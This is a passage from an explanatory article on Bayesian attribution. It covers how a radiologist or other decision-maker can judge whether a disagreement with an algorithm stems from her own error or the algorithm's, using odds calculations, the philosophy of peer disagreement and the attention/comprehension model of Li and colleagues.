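# Bayesian attribution: inferring whether a disagreement with an algorithm reflects its error or your own

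## What has to be inferred when an algorithm disagrees

Bayesian attribution is a way of working out why a person and an algorithm have reached different answers. The person knows both answers but cannot see the algorithm's reasons. They use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to judge how likely each possible cause is. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a theoretical model of doctors who receive a second diagnosis from an AI system. The same kinds of disagreement can arise over bail, finance and purchases, according to the paper.

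*AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) shows a simple example of the problem. A radiologist graded a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as negative. A commercial AI system circled an asymmetry in the outer part of the same breast and rated the examination as intermediate risk. The patient received no breast cancer diagnosis over the following year.

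The decision-maker is the person who forms a first judgement, sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Here, that is a radiologist who sees that circle after calling the scan clear and must decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. The algorithm is any automated source of a recommendation, from a simple risk score to a language model, and here it is the AI system. The attribution is what the radiologist comes to believe about the cause of the disagreement.

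Such disagreements can be routine. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists formed their own view before opening the algorithm's result. In each department, the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. The breast-imaging tool drew shapes on the areas it classified as malignant and gave no other information. In the department that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, one doctor first suspected the algorithm and then wavered: "Or maybe I was off, maybe the algorithm was more accurate."

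### Three questions and a decision

That doctor was asking who was right. Only evidence from outside the two opinions, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health, can settle this. Specialists therefore distinguish discrepancies from diagnostic errors. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* defines a discrepancy as a disagreement between interpretations, and a diagnostic error as an interpretation that is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, adds that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious doctors.

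Studies that count who was right can reach opposite results. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, includes mammogram readings that a consultant called clear and the AI flagged. The AI was right in 157 of them and the consultant in 79. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and the specialist who reviewed them agreed with the original report in all but two. Neither result applies easily to a new scan. The Singapore readings must contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, because in screening nearly all flags are false alarms. The reviewer in the lung study was another radiologist, whose opinion is a weaker standard than a patient's outcome, and many of the discrepancies concerned only the size, number or location of nodules.

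Each party's general reliability is a separate matter, and one number rarely captures it. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares radiologists with an algorithm on sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients a reader correctly clears. Sensitivity was nearly equal, at 69.9% for the radiologists and 67.1% for the algorithm, but specificity was 77.6% for the radiologists and 93.0% for the algorithm. Even two parties with identical records can disagree often. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison in which radiologists and an AI system each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of those false alarms overlapped, so knowing that their rates were equal would not have told a radiologist which of them had raised a false alarm on a given examination.

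There is also the question of why they disagree, and the answer doesn't always show who is right. In the opening case, the algorithm may have detected a real asymmetry that the radiologist never noticed, but the asymmetry may have been harmless. The radiologist would then have been correct despite overlooking it.

The probability that the algorithm is wrong does not by itself determine what to do. One of the breast radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues studied found a small oval area with sharp edges that had been stable for years, in a patient whose history suggested no raised risk. "It's probably normal tissue, but it looks so oval," she said, and she called the patient back, because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary test. Likewise, a decision-maker can think the algorithm is probably wrong and still have good reason to follow it.

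### Where a gap can come from

One party may have missed an abnormality. Brady attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to failing to see a visible abnormality, and 20–40% to misinterpreting one they did see. The lung tool in the hospital study also regularly failed to mark nodules that the radiologist had found. An algorithm can also mark something that is not an abnormality. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists shadows from the nipple and the shoulder blade, and blood vessels seen end-on, among the common causes of false alarms on chest X-rays.

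Li and colleagues call one kind of missed evidence an attention difference: the algorithm detects evidence that the decision-maker overlooked, in the area the decision-maker considers decisive. In a comprehension difference, the two disagree about which evidence is decisive. Bone age assessment provides an example of a comprehension difference. The radiologists in the hospital study gave most weight to the finger bones. They suspected that the algorithm might be relying on the wrist, and one said that if so they would perhaps disagree with it. Looking harder at the same X-ray would not have settled that disagreement.

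Sometimes one party has information that the other lacks. A breast radiologist dismissed several of the algorithm's marks because she had seen the same mass on scans from a couple of years earlier. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports that researchers suggested an AI system may have recalled more patients than radiologists did because it could not take earlier examinations into account. Li and colleagues treat an abnormality that the doctor attributes to an old condition as a matter of comprehension. That is a reasonable simplification for a model with two categories, but it blurs the practical difference between a radiologist who has an old scan she could show to anyone and one who has only her own judgement about what matters.

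A radiologist and an algorithm may also assess a patient the same way but apply different thresholds for a positive result. The "intermediate risk" rating in the opening case counts as positive or negative depending on the threshold the system's users choose. Developers commonly set such thresholds by weighing the harm of false alarms against that of misses, and a radiologist who is personally responsible for the outcome may weigh them differently. Answers can also appear to disagree because they use different units. The bone-age algorithm gave results in years and months, while the radiologists worked in whole years.

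The remaining source of disagreement is chance. Brady describes a 2010 study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 scans of the abdomen and pelvis without knowing what the earlier reports said. Half of those reports were their own. They differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. A radiologist who disagrees with an algorithm today might have agreed with it about the same scan last month, with no change in skill.

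### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule expresses these considerations numerically. It starts from a prior, the probability that a decision-maker gives a hypothesis before seeing the new evidence, and produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. The change depends on how well each rival hypothesis predicts the evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* defines as "likelihood". The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

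The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear but still puts the chance of cancer at 1 in 1,000, which is prior odds of 1 to 999. The algorithm then flags the scan. In the screening figures above, an algorithm flags 67.1% of patients with cancer and 7.0% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is 67.1 divided by 7.0, or about 9.6. The posterior odds are therefore 9.6 to 999, a probability of just under 1%.

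The flag has made cancer nearly ten times as likely, but the radiologist should still be about 99% sure that the scan is clear. Whether a 1% chance is enough to act on is a separate decision. In the population these figures come from, radiologists recalled 22.5% of patients, and only 0.5% of those they recalled had cancer, so by that standard a 1% chance was ample reason for more tests. To keep the mathematics simple, Li and colleagues assume that the doctor gives a positive diagnosis only when the probability of disease reaches one half.

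The ratio of 9.6 describes all patients screened, so using it here also assumes that the ratio is the same among scans the radiologist would read as clear. The two ratios can differ if she and the algorithm tend to miss the same cancers or mistake the same harmless shadows for cancer.

Bayesian attribution applies the same rule to causes instead of diseases. The hypotheses are "I overlooked something", "we weigh the same thing differently", and any other source of disagreement that the decision-maker takes seriously. The evidence is the disagreement. A cause becomes more probable if it would often produce a disagreement of this kind. Brady's shares, in which oversight is the more common fault, can't be used directly as the prior because they cover only cases in which the radiologist was wrong, and many disagreements involve no such error.

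### What "interpretable" means here

In the model of Li and colleagues, an algorithm is interpretable if it shows both what it observed and what it treated as decisive. The decision-maker can then see the source of a disagreement directly. If the algorithm is uninterpretable and shows only its recommendation, she has to infer the source.

This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which people call a system interpretable or transparent if they understand in general how it works. A radiologist might know how engineers built and trained an algorithm, and how it performed in trials, but have no idea why it circled a particular patch of tissue. Lebovitz and colleagues also distinguish evaluating a tool as a whole from knowing the reasoning behind one result. Marks on an image do not meet the definition either. Li and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who can see every abnormality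 the AI flagged on a breast X-ray but cannot tell how much importance it gave to each. The breast-imaging tool in the hospital study was partly transparent in this way, and one doctor there complained that it had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her.

The definition also assumes that the displayed reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation, so a plausible explanation made up afterwards would not count. An interpretable algorithm can still be inaccurate, because it can show exactly how it reached a recommendation even when it reached it for bad reasons.

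### Where the question came from

Psychologists have long studied how people take advice. In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the answer moved, which shows how much weight the person gave the advice but reveals less about why they thought the two estimates differed.

A second body of research examines why people resist advice from algorithms in particular, including after seeing one err. Li and colleagues cite Tong and colleagues (2021), who found that employees trusted feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs once they knew it came from an AI. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that drivers were less likely to follow an AI's recommendation when it contradicted their own experience or what their peers were doing.

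Researchers studying explanations have mostly sought a remedy in giving people more information. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on ethical grounds that doctors who can understand how a model reached its recommendation can better decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster, Mahmood and Huang, 2024) examined the practical side with physicians at several sites. A leader of AI research at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied disagreed that explanations were necessary, so long as users could see that a tool performed well. Lebovitz and colleagues found this view out of touch with the radiologists' experience, but they also concluded that explanations would not guarantee that doctors used an algorithm's results. Of three departments with unexplained results, only the lung radiologists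 regularly used them in their diagnoses, and they did so by spending extra time on each marked spot.

In October 2024, Li, Li, Luo and Zhang posted a model, since revised, that combines attribution with interpretability. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Decision-Makers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from doctors to decision-makers in general. Its main result, which goes against most work on explanations, is that an algorithm can be more persuasive when its reasons are hidden, because a person who cannot see why they disagree has to allow that they may have missed something.

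## Judging who is wrong from the two answers alone

A decision-maker can judge whether she or an algorithm is more likely to be wrong before working out why they disagree. She needs the two answers and a rough idea of how often each is right about similar questions.

### The two-answer rule

Suppose a question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, has two possible answers that are equally likely before anyone looks. Whichever answer is true, the decision-maker is correct with probability h and the algorithm with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among patients with the same true answer, the algorithm errs equally often on the scans she gets wrong and the scans she gets right.

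When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The algorithm is right and she is wrong with probability a(1 − h). She is right and the algorithm is wrong with probability h(1 − a). So the odds that she is the one in error are

a(1 − h) to h(1 − a)

Suppose she is right 75% of the time and the algorithm 85%. Over 400 scans, on average, both will be right on 255, both will be wrong on 15, only she will be wrong on 85, and only the algorithm will be wrong on 45. She is therefore wrong in 85 of their 130 disagreements, a probability of 0.65. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, she should follow the algorithm, although always doing so means giving up a correct answer in more than a third of their disagreements.

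An average accuracy does not distinguish obvious scans from doubtful ones. Suppose the decision-maker feels 95% sure about this scan. If her confidence is calibrated, meaning that she is right on 95% of the scans she feels that sure about, then h should be 0.95 instead of 0.75. The odds that she is wrong become 0.0425 to 0.1425, and the probability drops to 0.23. This result depends on her calibration, and people are often overconfident.

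The algorithm's accuracy may also need adjusting for how easy the case is. Scans she finds easy may be easy for the algorithm too, and if it is right about 95% of those, the probability that she is wrong goes back up to 0.50. A decision-maker who raises h for an easy case but leaves a at its average will side with herself too often.

### Base rates, shared errors and private information

When one answer is more common than the other, the odds of being right shift towards whoever gave the common answer. Suppose only one patient in ten has a fracture. If the decision-maker sees no fracture and the algorithm reports one, we multiply the odds of 85 to 45 by the prior odds of a fracture, 1 to 9, and the probability that she is wrong falls from 0.65 to 0.17. If she reports the fracture and the algorithm doesn't, the probability that she is wrong rises to 0.94, even though both accuracies are unchanged.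 This adjustment applies only when h is a general accuracy. A calibrated confidence of 0.95 in this one scan already accounts for the rarity of fractures, so applying the base rate again would count it twice.

Accuracy can also differ between sick and healthy patients, as it did in the comparison of radiologists with a mammography algorithm described earlier. Sensitivity and specificity then replace h and a. On those figures, the algorithm's flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 9.6, and a radiologist's clear reading multiplies them by about 0.39. If their errors are independent, the two results together multiply the odds by 3.7. Where one patient in 1,000 has cancer, a patient whose scan the algorithm flags and the radiologist clears has about a 0.4% probability of cancer.

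Independence is the least safe of the assumptions, because a faint fracture is hard for everyone to detect. Let c be the probability that both parties are wrong about the same scan. The decision-maker alone is wrong with probability (1 − h) − c, and the algorithm alone with probability (1 − a) − c. With accuracies of 0.75 and 0.85, independence makes c about 0.04, and the decision-maker is wrong in about 65% of disagreements. If the two tend to fail on the same hard scans, c might be 0.10. They will then disagree on 20% of scans instead of 32.5%, but she will be wrong in 75% of those disagreements. Shared errors therefore make it more likely that the less accurate party is wrong when the two disagree. If errors tend to fall on different scans, that probability drops slightly, reaching about 63% if the two are never wrong together. If the parties are equally accurate, each is wrong in half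 of their disagreements, regardless of the correlation.

Correlation also matters when several algorithms disagree with the same person. If two independent algorithms, each with an accuracy of 0.85, both contradict her, the probability that she is wrong rises from 0.65 to 0.91. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.65. The philosopher Kelly makes the same point about people in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, using an example from G. A. Cohen. Philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, and those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that if a student believes something because a teacher does, the student's belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. Even if two people haven't influenced each other, their agreement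 is only one piece of evidence to someone who knew in advance that they would respond to the same evidence in the same way.

Private information favours the party who has it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for the simplest case, in which someone trusts an adviser's judgement completely but knows something the adviser doesn't. A forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't adopt the 5%, and shouldn't ignore it either. He should believe what the forecaster would believe if someone told her about the clouds. In symbols, where P is the listener's probability, P′ the adviser's and X the listener's extra information:

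P(H given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H given X)

With partial trust, the extra information can enter the odds as one more likelihood ratio. Suppose a radiologist has an old scan that already shows the suspicious line, and that such a scan is four times as likely to turn up if she is right as if the algorithm is. The odds of 85 to 45 against her become 85 to 180, and the probability that she is wrong falls from 0.65 to 0.32. She can use the old scan this way only if her accuracy of 0.75 describes readings made without old scans. If she normally has them, her accuracy already reflects their value. The algorithm may also have private information, such as a laboratory result that she hasn't opened, which would raise the probability that she is wrong.

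### When the algorithm's reliability is uncertain

A hospital that has just installed a tool may not know how accurate the tool is on its patients. Suppose the decision-maker knows her own accuracy is 0.8 but thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be a good one, with accuracy 0.9, or a poor one, with accuracy 0.6. A disagreement is now evidence about the algorithm's accuracy as well as about the scan. Out of 100 scans, she should expect 35 disagreements, divided as follows.

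| | She is wrong | The algorithm is wrong | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Poor algorithm | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Of the 35 disagreements, 13 involve the good algorithm, so one disagreement lowers the probability that she has the good one from 0.50 to 0.37. An agreement would have raised it to 0.57. She can make either update without being told who was right. Disagreement counts against the algorithm because she is right more often than not, so a good algorithm would agree with her more often than a poor one would. If she were guessing, with an accuracy of 0.5, both kinds of algorithm would disagree with her equally often and she would learn nothing about which one she had.

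The more accurate she thinks she is, the more a disagreement lowers her trust in the algorithm. If she believes her accuracy is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, the same disagreement lowers her probability that the algorithm is the good one to 0.25, so she loses trust in it faster than she should, without any evidence that it has made a mistake.

The table also gives the probability that she is wrong about this scan, which is 15 out of 35, or 0.43. This figure already takes the disagreement into account. The disagreement also lowers the algorithm's expected accuracy from 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and 0.6, to 0.71. Putting 0.71 into the two-answer rule in place of 0.75 would count the disagreement twice and give too low a probability that she is wrong, 0.38.

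It is a mistake because it uses the disagreement twice, first to lower her opinion of the algorithm and then, in the two-answer rule, to decide who is wrong. This amounts to reasoning, "It disagreed with me, so it is probably not very good, and since it is not very good I can discount its disagreement." The lowered accuracy applies to the next scan. If she and the algorithm disagree again about a different patient, and she still hasn't learned who was right the first time, 0.38 is the correct probability that she is wrong about the second scan.

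### Judging a source by how surprising its answer is

Philosophers have built similar models for witnesses and scientific instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, and elsewhere in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, consider a source that is either perfectly reliable or produces its reports at random. Let s be the prior probability that the source is reliable, p the prior probability of what it reports, and r the probability that a random source would have made that report. After the report,

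probability that the source is reliable = ps / (ps + r(1 − s))

Let p be the probability a person gave to what the source reports, and r the probability that a random source would report it. The source becomes more likely to be reliable in her view if p is greater than r, and less likely if p is smaller. Suppose she starts with a 0.50 probability that the source is reliable and thinks a random source would say yes or no with equal probability. If the source reports something she thought 80% likely, the probability that it is reliable rises to 0.62. It falls to 0.29 if she thought the report 20% likely, and to 0.09 if she thought it 5% likely.

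The 20% case closely matches the table above. A source that is either perfect or random is right 75% of the time on average, as the uncertain algorithm was, and the probability that the person is wrong is again 0.43. But the source's standing falls to 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the algorithm, because the drop in standing depends on how far apart the possible accuracies are as well as on their average. The probability that the person is wrong depends only on the average.

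In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) apply this kind of inference to news. Readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality think better of it when its reports match what they already believed. This gives an outlet that wants a good reputation a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' expectations. The developer of a diagnostic tool would have the same reason to slant its results towards the staff's expectations if hospitals judged such tools by how often they agreed with the staff.

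A surprising answer doesn't always count against its source. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* gives the example of a large, fair lottery. Any particular winning number is extremely improbable beforehand, but it would be absurd to trust a witness less for reporting one. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the reported number had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and a witness choosing at random would have had the same chance of naming it. Since p equals r in the formula above, the report doesn't change how much we should trust the witness. Similarly, when an algorithm gives a child's bone age to the nearest month, any exact answer is improbable beforehand. A doctor should trust the algorithm less only if the answer's prior probability is much lower than the chance of picking it at random.

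Several independent witnesses who agree on something implausible can inspire more confidence than if they had agreed on something plausible. Bovens and Hartmann analyse this effect, which they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. In the lottery, suppose each witness is as likely to be reliable as not. If there are only two tickets, one witness who names a winner makes that ticket 75% likely to have won, and a second who names the same ticket makes it 90% likely. With 100 tickets, one witness makes the named ticket only about 50% likely, but two who agree make it 99% likely, because two people choosing at random would hardly ever pick the same wrong ticket. For the same reason, two algorithms that report the same unexpected abnormality in the same place deserve more attention, provided that they didn't learn it from the same data.

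### Whether your own view of the case may count

The decision-maker needs a value for h to do any of these calculations. Suppose she says she is almost certainly right because she has studied the X-ray and can see that the bone is intact. She would then be dismissing the algorithm's answer on the basis of the same reading it contradicts. Philosophers who work on "peer disagreement" have argued over whether this is legitimate. They study what to believe when someone who has the same evidence, and is equally good at judging the question, reaches a different answer.

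Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who work out in their heads what each person at a restaurant table owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The first friend would beg the question if she argued that the other must have made the error because the share is $43. She should explain the disagreement without relying on her reasoning about the bill, and if her own error explains it as well as her friend's error would, she should move towards her friend's answer.

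In his view, this holds even though the reasoning is her own. Before doing the sums, she would have said that the two of them were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. She already knew then that she would find her own working convincing, so finding it convincing gives her no new evidence. He compares the friends to two watches of the same make with equally good records. If one's own watch shows 4:10 and the other person's shows 4:20, the difference is as much evidence that one's own is slow as that the other is fast.

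Christensen also describes two doctors who have examined the same patient and shared everything they know. One thinks theory A is 65% likely because it is simpler. The other thinks theory B is 65% likely because it fits the data a little better. This is a comprehension difference in the terms used here, since neither has overlooked anything. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. The doctor who favours theory A can't reasonably accept that her colleague's view is equally well supported and still prescribe the treatment just because her own view is hers. She must either think her colleague has weighed the evidence less well than she has or become less sure of theory A.

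Elga reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the alternative would permit an absurd kind of reasoning, which he calls bootstrapping. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts without ever learning the results. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that she was right each time they disagreed. After many disagreements, she could conclude that she had the better record, and so was the better judge, just by counting the disagreements and blaming her friend for most of them.

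Elga's own rule, the equal weight view, also covers unequal judges. Your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned before thinking about the case, given what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If you thought beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements in very hot weather, then when you disagree on a very hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. The two-answer rule works the same way. If a decision-maker's accuracy is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.85, she should expect to be wrong in 65% of their disagreements before she sees any scans. Elga would have her keep to that figure unless something about the circumstances changes it.

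Elga allows the circumstances to include how confident each person feels, so it is legitimate to replace h with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. This figure is her accuracy on past scans about which she felt equally sure, and it doesn't depend on whether this particular bone is intact.

Kelly has argued against this view since 2005. At first he held that how far each party should revise their opinion depends on who assessed the evidence better. He later granted that someone who has reasoned perfectly should still lose some confidence when an equally good judge disagrees. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should be less sure of it after several colleagues independently call it unsound. But in Kelly's "total evidence view", the original evidence still counts alongside the opinions.

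Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8, an equally good judge gives it 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both must move to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported, so the person who read it correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Kelly also describes two people who give a hypothesis 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, their shared belief is then reasonable, although neither had any good grounds for it.

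Kelly also imagines an engineer who builds a device that predicts rain correctly 70% of the time, as often as she and her colleagues do. He sees no reason why a colleague's opinion should override the rest of her evidence when a reading from an equally reliable device would just be added to it. The two-answer rule is consistent with his argument to the extent that it treats a person and a machine of equal accuracy the same way. It does not settle whether the decision-maker's own reading of the evidence should count as evidence about the bone or as one more opinion with a known accuracy.

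### Testing the two positions

The joint calculation can show when bootstrapping happens. Suppose the decision-maker knows no more about her own accuracy than about the algorithm's, and each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. One disagreement then lowers the probability of the higher accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40 for both. She should trust both less, as with Christensen's two watches, but she has no evidence about which is better. In the earlier example, only the algorithm's estimated accuracy fell, because she treated her own as known to be 0.8. That is fair if the figure came from an audit of her past readings. If it came from how convincing she finds her own readings, she is doing the bootstrapping that Elga objects to.

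Kelly replies that Elga's argument doesn't apply to him, since he never says that a person should favour herself by a fixed amount in every disagreement. The evidence will sometimes show that her friend erred and sometimes that she did. He also thinks that a ban on learning from disagreements goes too far. A student might reasonably take a classmate for an equal after the first meeting of a seminar, then change her mind by the end of term after hearing the classmate defend several positions with weak arguments. He points out that, under such a ban, her judgement would oddly depend on the order in which she learned the classmate's views. If she learned first about everything on which they agree, she would accept the classmate as an equal and be stuck with that judgement, but she would never accept the classmate as an equal if she learned first about their disagreements.

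Bayes' rule avoids this last problem. In the example with the good and poor algorithms, a disagreement and an agreement, in either order, bring the probability that the algorithm is the good one to 0.44.

Kelly's main claim is harder to put into practice. He thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly usually has better grounds for believing so than someone who has misread it, but he accepts that the two cases may feel exactly the same. In 100 disagreements between equally accurate readers, a reader who always stood her ground would be right in 50. To do better by following Kelly, she would need some sign, such as a feeling of certainty or a clear image, that distinguished those 50 from the rest. But if the sign is reliable, her record will show that she is more accurate when it is present, and Elga and Christensen would already allow her to use a higher h. Without a sign, she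 can't tell when to stand her ground. The independent assessment is therefore better advice about what to do in a disagreement. Kelly's objections are stronger as a reminder that two people who agree or compromise may both have misread the evidence, and that looking at the scan again can be more useful than adjusting the odds.

Kelly's and Elga's views are closest when a decision-maker sees only the algorithm's answer. Kelly considers two thermometers that have been equally reliable and now read 68 and 72 degrees, and agrees that their owners should favour neither, since nobody can see what went on inside. He says the same about disagreeing with a person whose reasons are unknown, because that person may have relied on something the other has missed. He disagrees with Elga about people who have compared their reasons, because each can then notice the other's mistake. An algorithm that shows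 only its recommendation doesn't give the decision-maker that opportunity.

The debate has continued. David Christensen's faculty page at Brown University lists a 2026 book, *Judging One's Own Case*, on how people should respond to the possibility that bias or some other factor has impaired their reasoning.

### When the other answer is absurd

Christensen changes the restaurant story so that the friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill. Surely nobody has to treat $43 and $450 as equally likely. But the obvious reason to reject $450 is that it can't be right, and that seems to be the kind of appeal to the disputed question that he rules out by requiring an independent assessment.

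Christensen replies that the person who got $43 did the sum and also checked that one share can't exceed the total, and a check like that goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic. She also has good reason to think that her friend didn't make the check. She is justified because the method is reliable, whoever uses it. He argues that the force of her conviction isn't enough by imagining two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are almost always right. If one "sees" that a number is prime and the other "sees" that it isn't, each should become less sure, however obvious the answer seems.

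Elga discusses a similar bill, with answers of $28 and $280, and treats the absurdity of an answer as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you might think that you and your friend are equally likely to be right if you disagree, but that you are much more likely to be right if her answer also strikes you as insane. If you then learn that she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong half the time in past cases like this, you are again equally likely to be right.

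Kelly thinks none of this is necessary. The diner knows that the total is less than $450, and that evidence is strong enough to outweigh any one friend's opinion. His explanation is certainly the simplest. He and Elga disagree about cases where each party finds the other's answer ridiculous and their past records give no reason to prefer either. Elga would have them treat the answers as equally likely, while Kelly would let the one whose reasoning is sound remain fairly confident.

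An algorithm usually has no reaction to the doctor's answer, so only she can find the other's answer absurd. The value of that impression as evidence depends on how often answers that struck her as absurd have turned out to be right. Suppose that when the algorithm alone is wrong, its answer looks absurd to her 10% of the time, and that when she alone is wrong, it looks absurd 1% of the time. The odds of 85 to 45 that she is wrong then fall to 8.5 to 45, and the probability drops from 0.65 to 0.16. A bone age of 40 for a six-year-old would justify an even larger shift, since she can reject it without reading the X-ray. But a mark on a patch of bone where she sees nothing may seem absurd only because she has missed the fracture, so in that case her impression should count for little.

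### Clinicians and algorithms as peers

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, argue that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate while making it harder to judge how reliable a given diagnosis is, and that this uncertainty can undermine a clinician's authority. Elga's rule helps explain this difficulty. An algorithm's average accuracy may be easy to find out, and that is enough to decide whether it counts as a peer in general, but the circumstances of a particular disagreement are harder to assess. A doctor can notice that a colleague is exhausted or has rushed, but she may not know that a patient differs from those the developers trained the algorithm on, and so may have no reason to depart from the algorithm's average accuracy when she should.

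Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a practical answer, which they call a rule of disagreement. The doctor in charge proceeds if the algorithm's second opinion agrees with hers; otherwise, another doctor gives an opinion to resolve the disagreement.

With the accuracies used at the start of this section, and a second doctor who is also right 75% of the time, this would work fairly well. The second doctor would have to review 130 of the 400 scans. If she agrees with the algorithm, the probability that the first doctor is wrong rises from 0.65 to 0.85, and if she agrees with her colleague, it falls to 0.39. Following the majority would give the right answer on 88% of all scans, compared with 85% for the algorithm alone and 75% for the first doctor.

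Those figures hold only if all three make their errors independently. Two doctors with similar training probably don't, so the second doctor's support for the first should count for less. The rule also doesn't help with the 15 scans that the first doctor and the algorithm both get wrong, because nobody else looks at a scan when those two agree.

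## Using the algorithm's reasons to find the source of a disagreement

If an algorithm shows its reasons, the decision-maker can see why it disagrees with her. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use a version of the model introduced earlier to work out when those reasons should change her mind.

### Two places to look

Suppose a hiring manager is deciding whether to interview an applicant for a job in site safety. The hidden state is whether the applicant would do the job well. The manager can look in two places in the application, a list of certificates and a work history. One is decisive, meaning that it contains a positive feature if and only if the applicant is suitable. The other is noise, and may contain a positive feature either way. Neither the manager nor the algorithm can identify the decisive place with certainty.

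Each of them has two skills. Attention skill is the probability of noticing a positive feature that is present. Comprehension skill is the probability of judging correctly which place is decisive. This probability is at least one half, because a coin toss would be right half the time.

In symbols, Z is the state and ε is the noise, and each is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). C is the decisive place, which is equally likely to be either of the two. The features X are then

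X(C) = Z and X(other place) = ε

The table lists the remaining quantities, with the values that Li and colleagues use to plot an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Probability that the state is positive | 0.247 |
| λ | Probability that the noise is positive | 0.230 |
| π_D | Decision-maker's attention skill | 0.819 |
| π_A | Algorithm's attention skill | 0.916 |
| p_D | Decision-maker's comprehension skill | varies |
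| p_A | Algorithm's comprehension skill | 0.775 |

The strongest assumption is that either party can miss evidence but neither can imagine it. If a place contains no positive feature, nobody sees one there, so any positive feature that either party reports must exist. The model also assumes that the parties make their errors independently, and that λ ≤ γ < ½. Suitable applicants are therefore in the minority, and positive features are at least as common in the decisive place as in the other one. Finally, each party's skills must satisfy

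(1/γ + 1/λ − 2)p + π > 1/λ

Under this condition, someone who sees a positive feature only in the place she regards as noise will still say no. With the values in the table, the condition holds for the manager if her comprehension skill is above about 0.55.

Li and colleagues use these assumptions, and the earlier rule that a yes needs a probability of at least one half, to prove that each party answers yes exactly when they see a positive feature in the place they treat as decisive.

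### Sorting the disagreement

Suppose the manager treats the certificates as decisive, sees none and says no. The algorithm recommends an interview. There are three ways this can happen:

- The algorithm also treats the certificates as decisive, and it found one.
- The algorithm treats the work history as decisive and found relevant experience there, but it also found a certificate.
- The algorithm treats the work history as decisive and found relevant experience there, and it found no certificate.

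The first two are attention differences and the last is a comprehension difference. Li and colleagues sort them by what the algorithm observed in the place the manager treats as decisive. In the second case, the manager and the algorithm also treat different places as decisive, but this hardly matters because the manager has learned of a certificate that would have changed her answer.

A disagreement can be a comprehension difference rather than an attention difference even when the person missed evidence. The third case is still a comprehension difference if the manager skimmed the work history and overlooked the experience that the algorithm relies on, because she would have said no even if she had read every line.

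Li and colleagues then prove that an attention difference should always change the manager's mind, whatever her skills, and that a comprehension difference should do so only if her comprehension skill is at or below a threshold. With the values above, a manager who has seen no positive feature in either place initially gives the applicant about a 6% chance of being suitable. The next table shows the probability after she sees the algorithm's reasons, for two levels of comprehension skill.

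| What the algorithm found | p_D = 0.75 | p_D = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate only | 92% | 96% |
| A certificate and experience | 100% | 100% |
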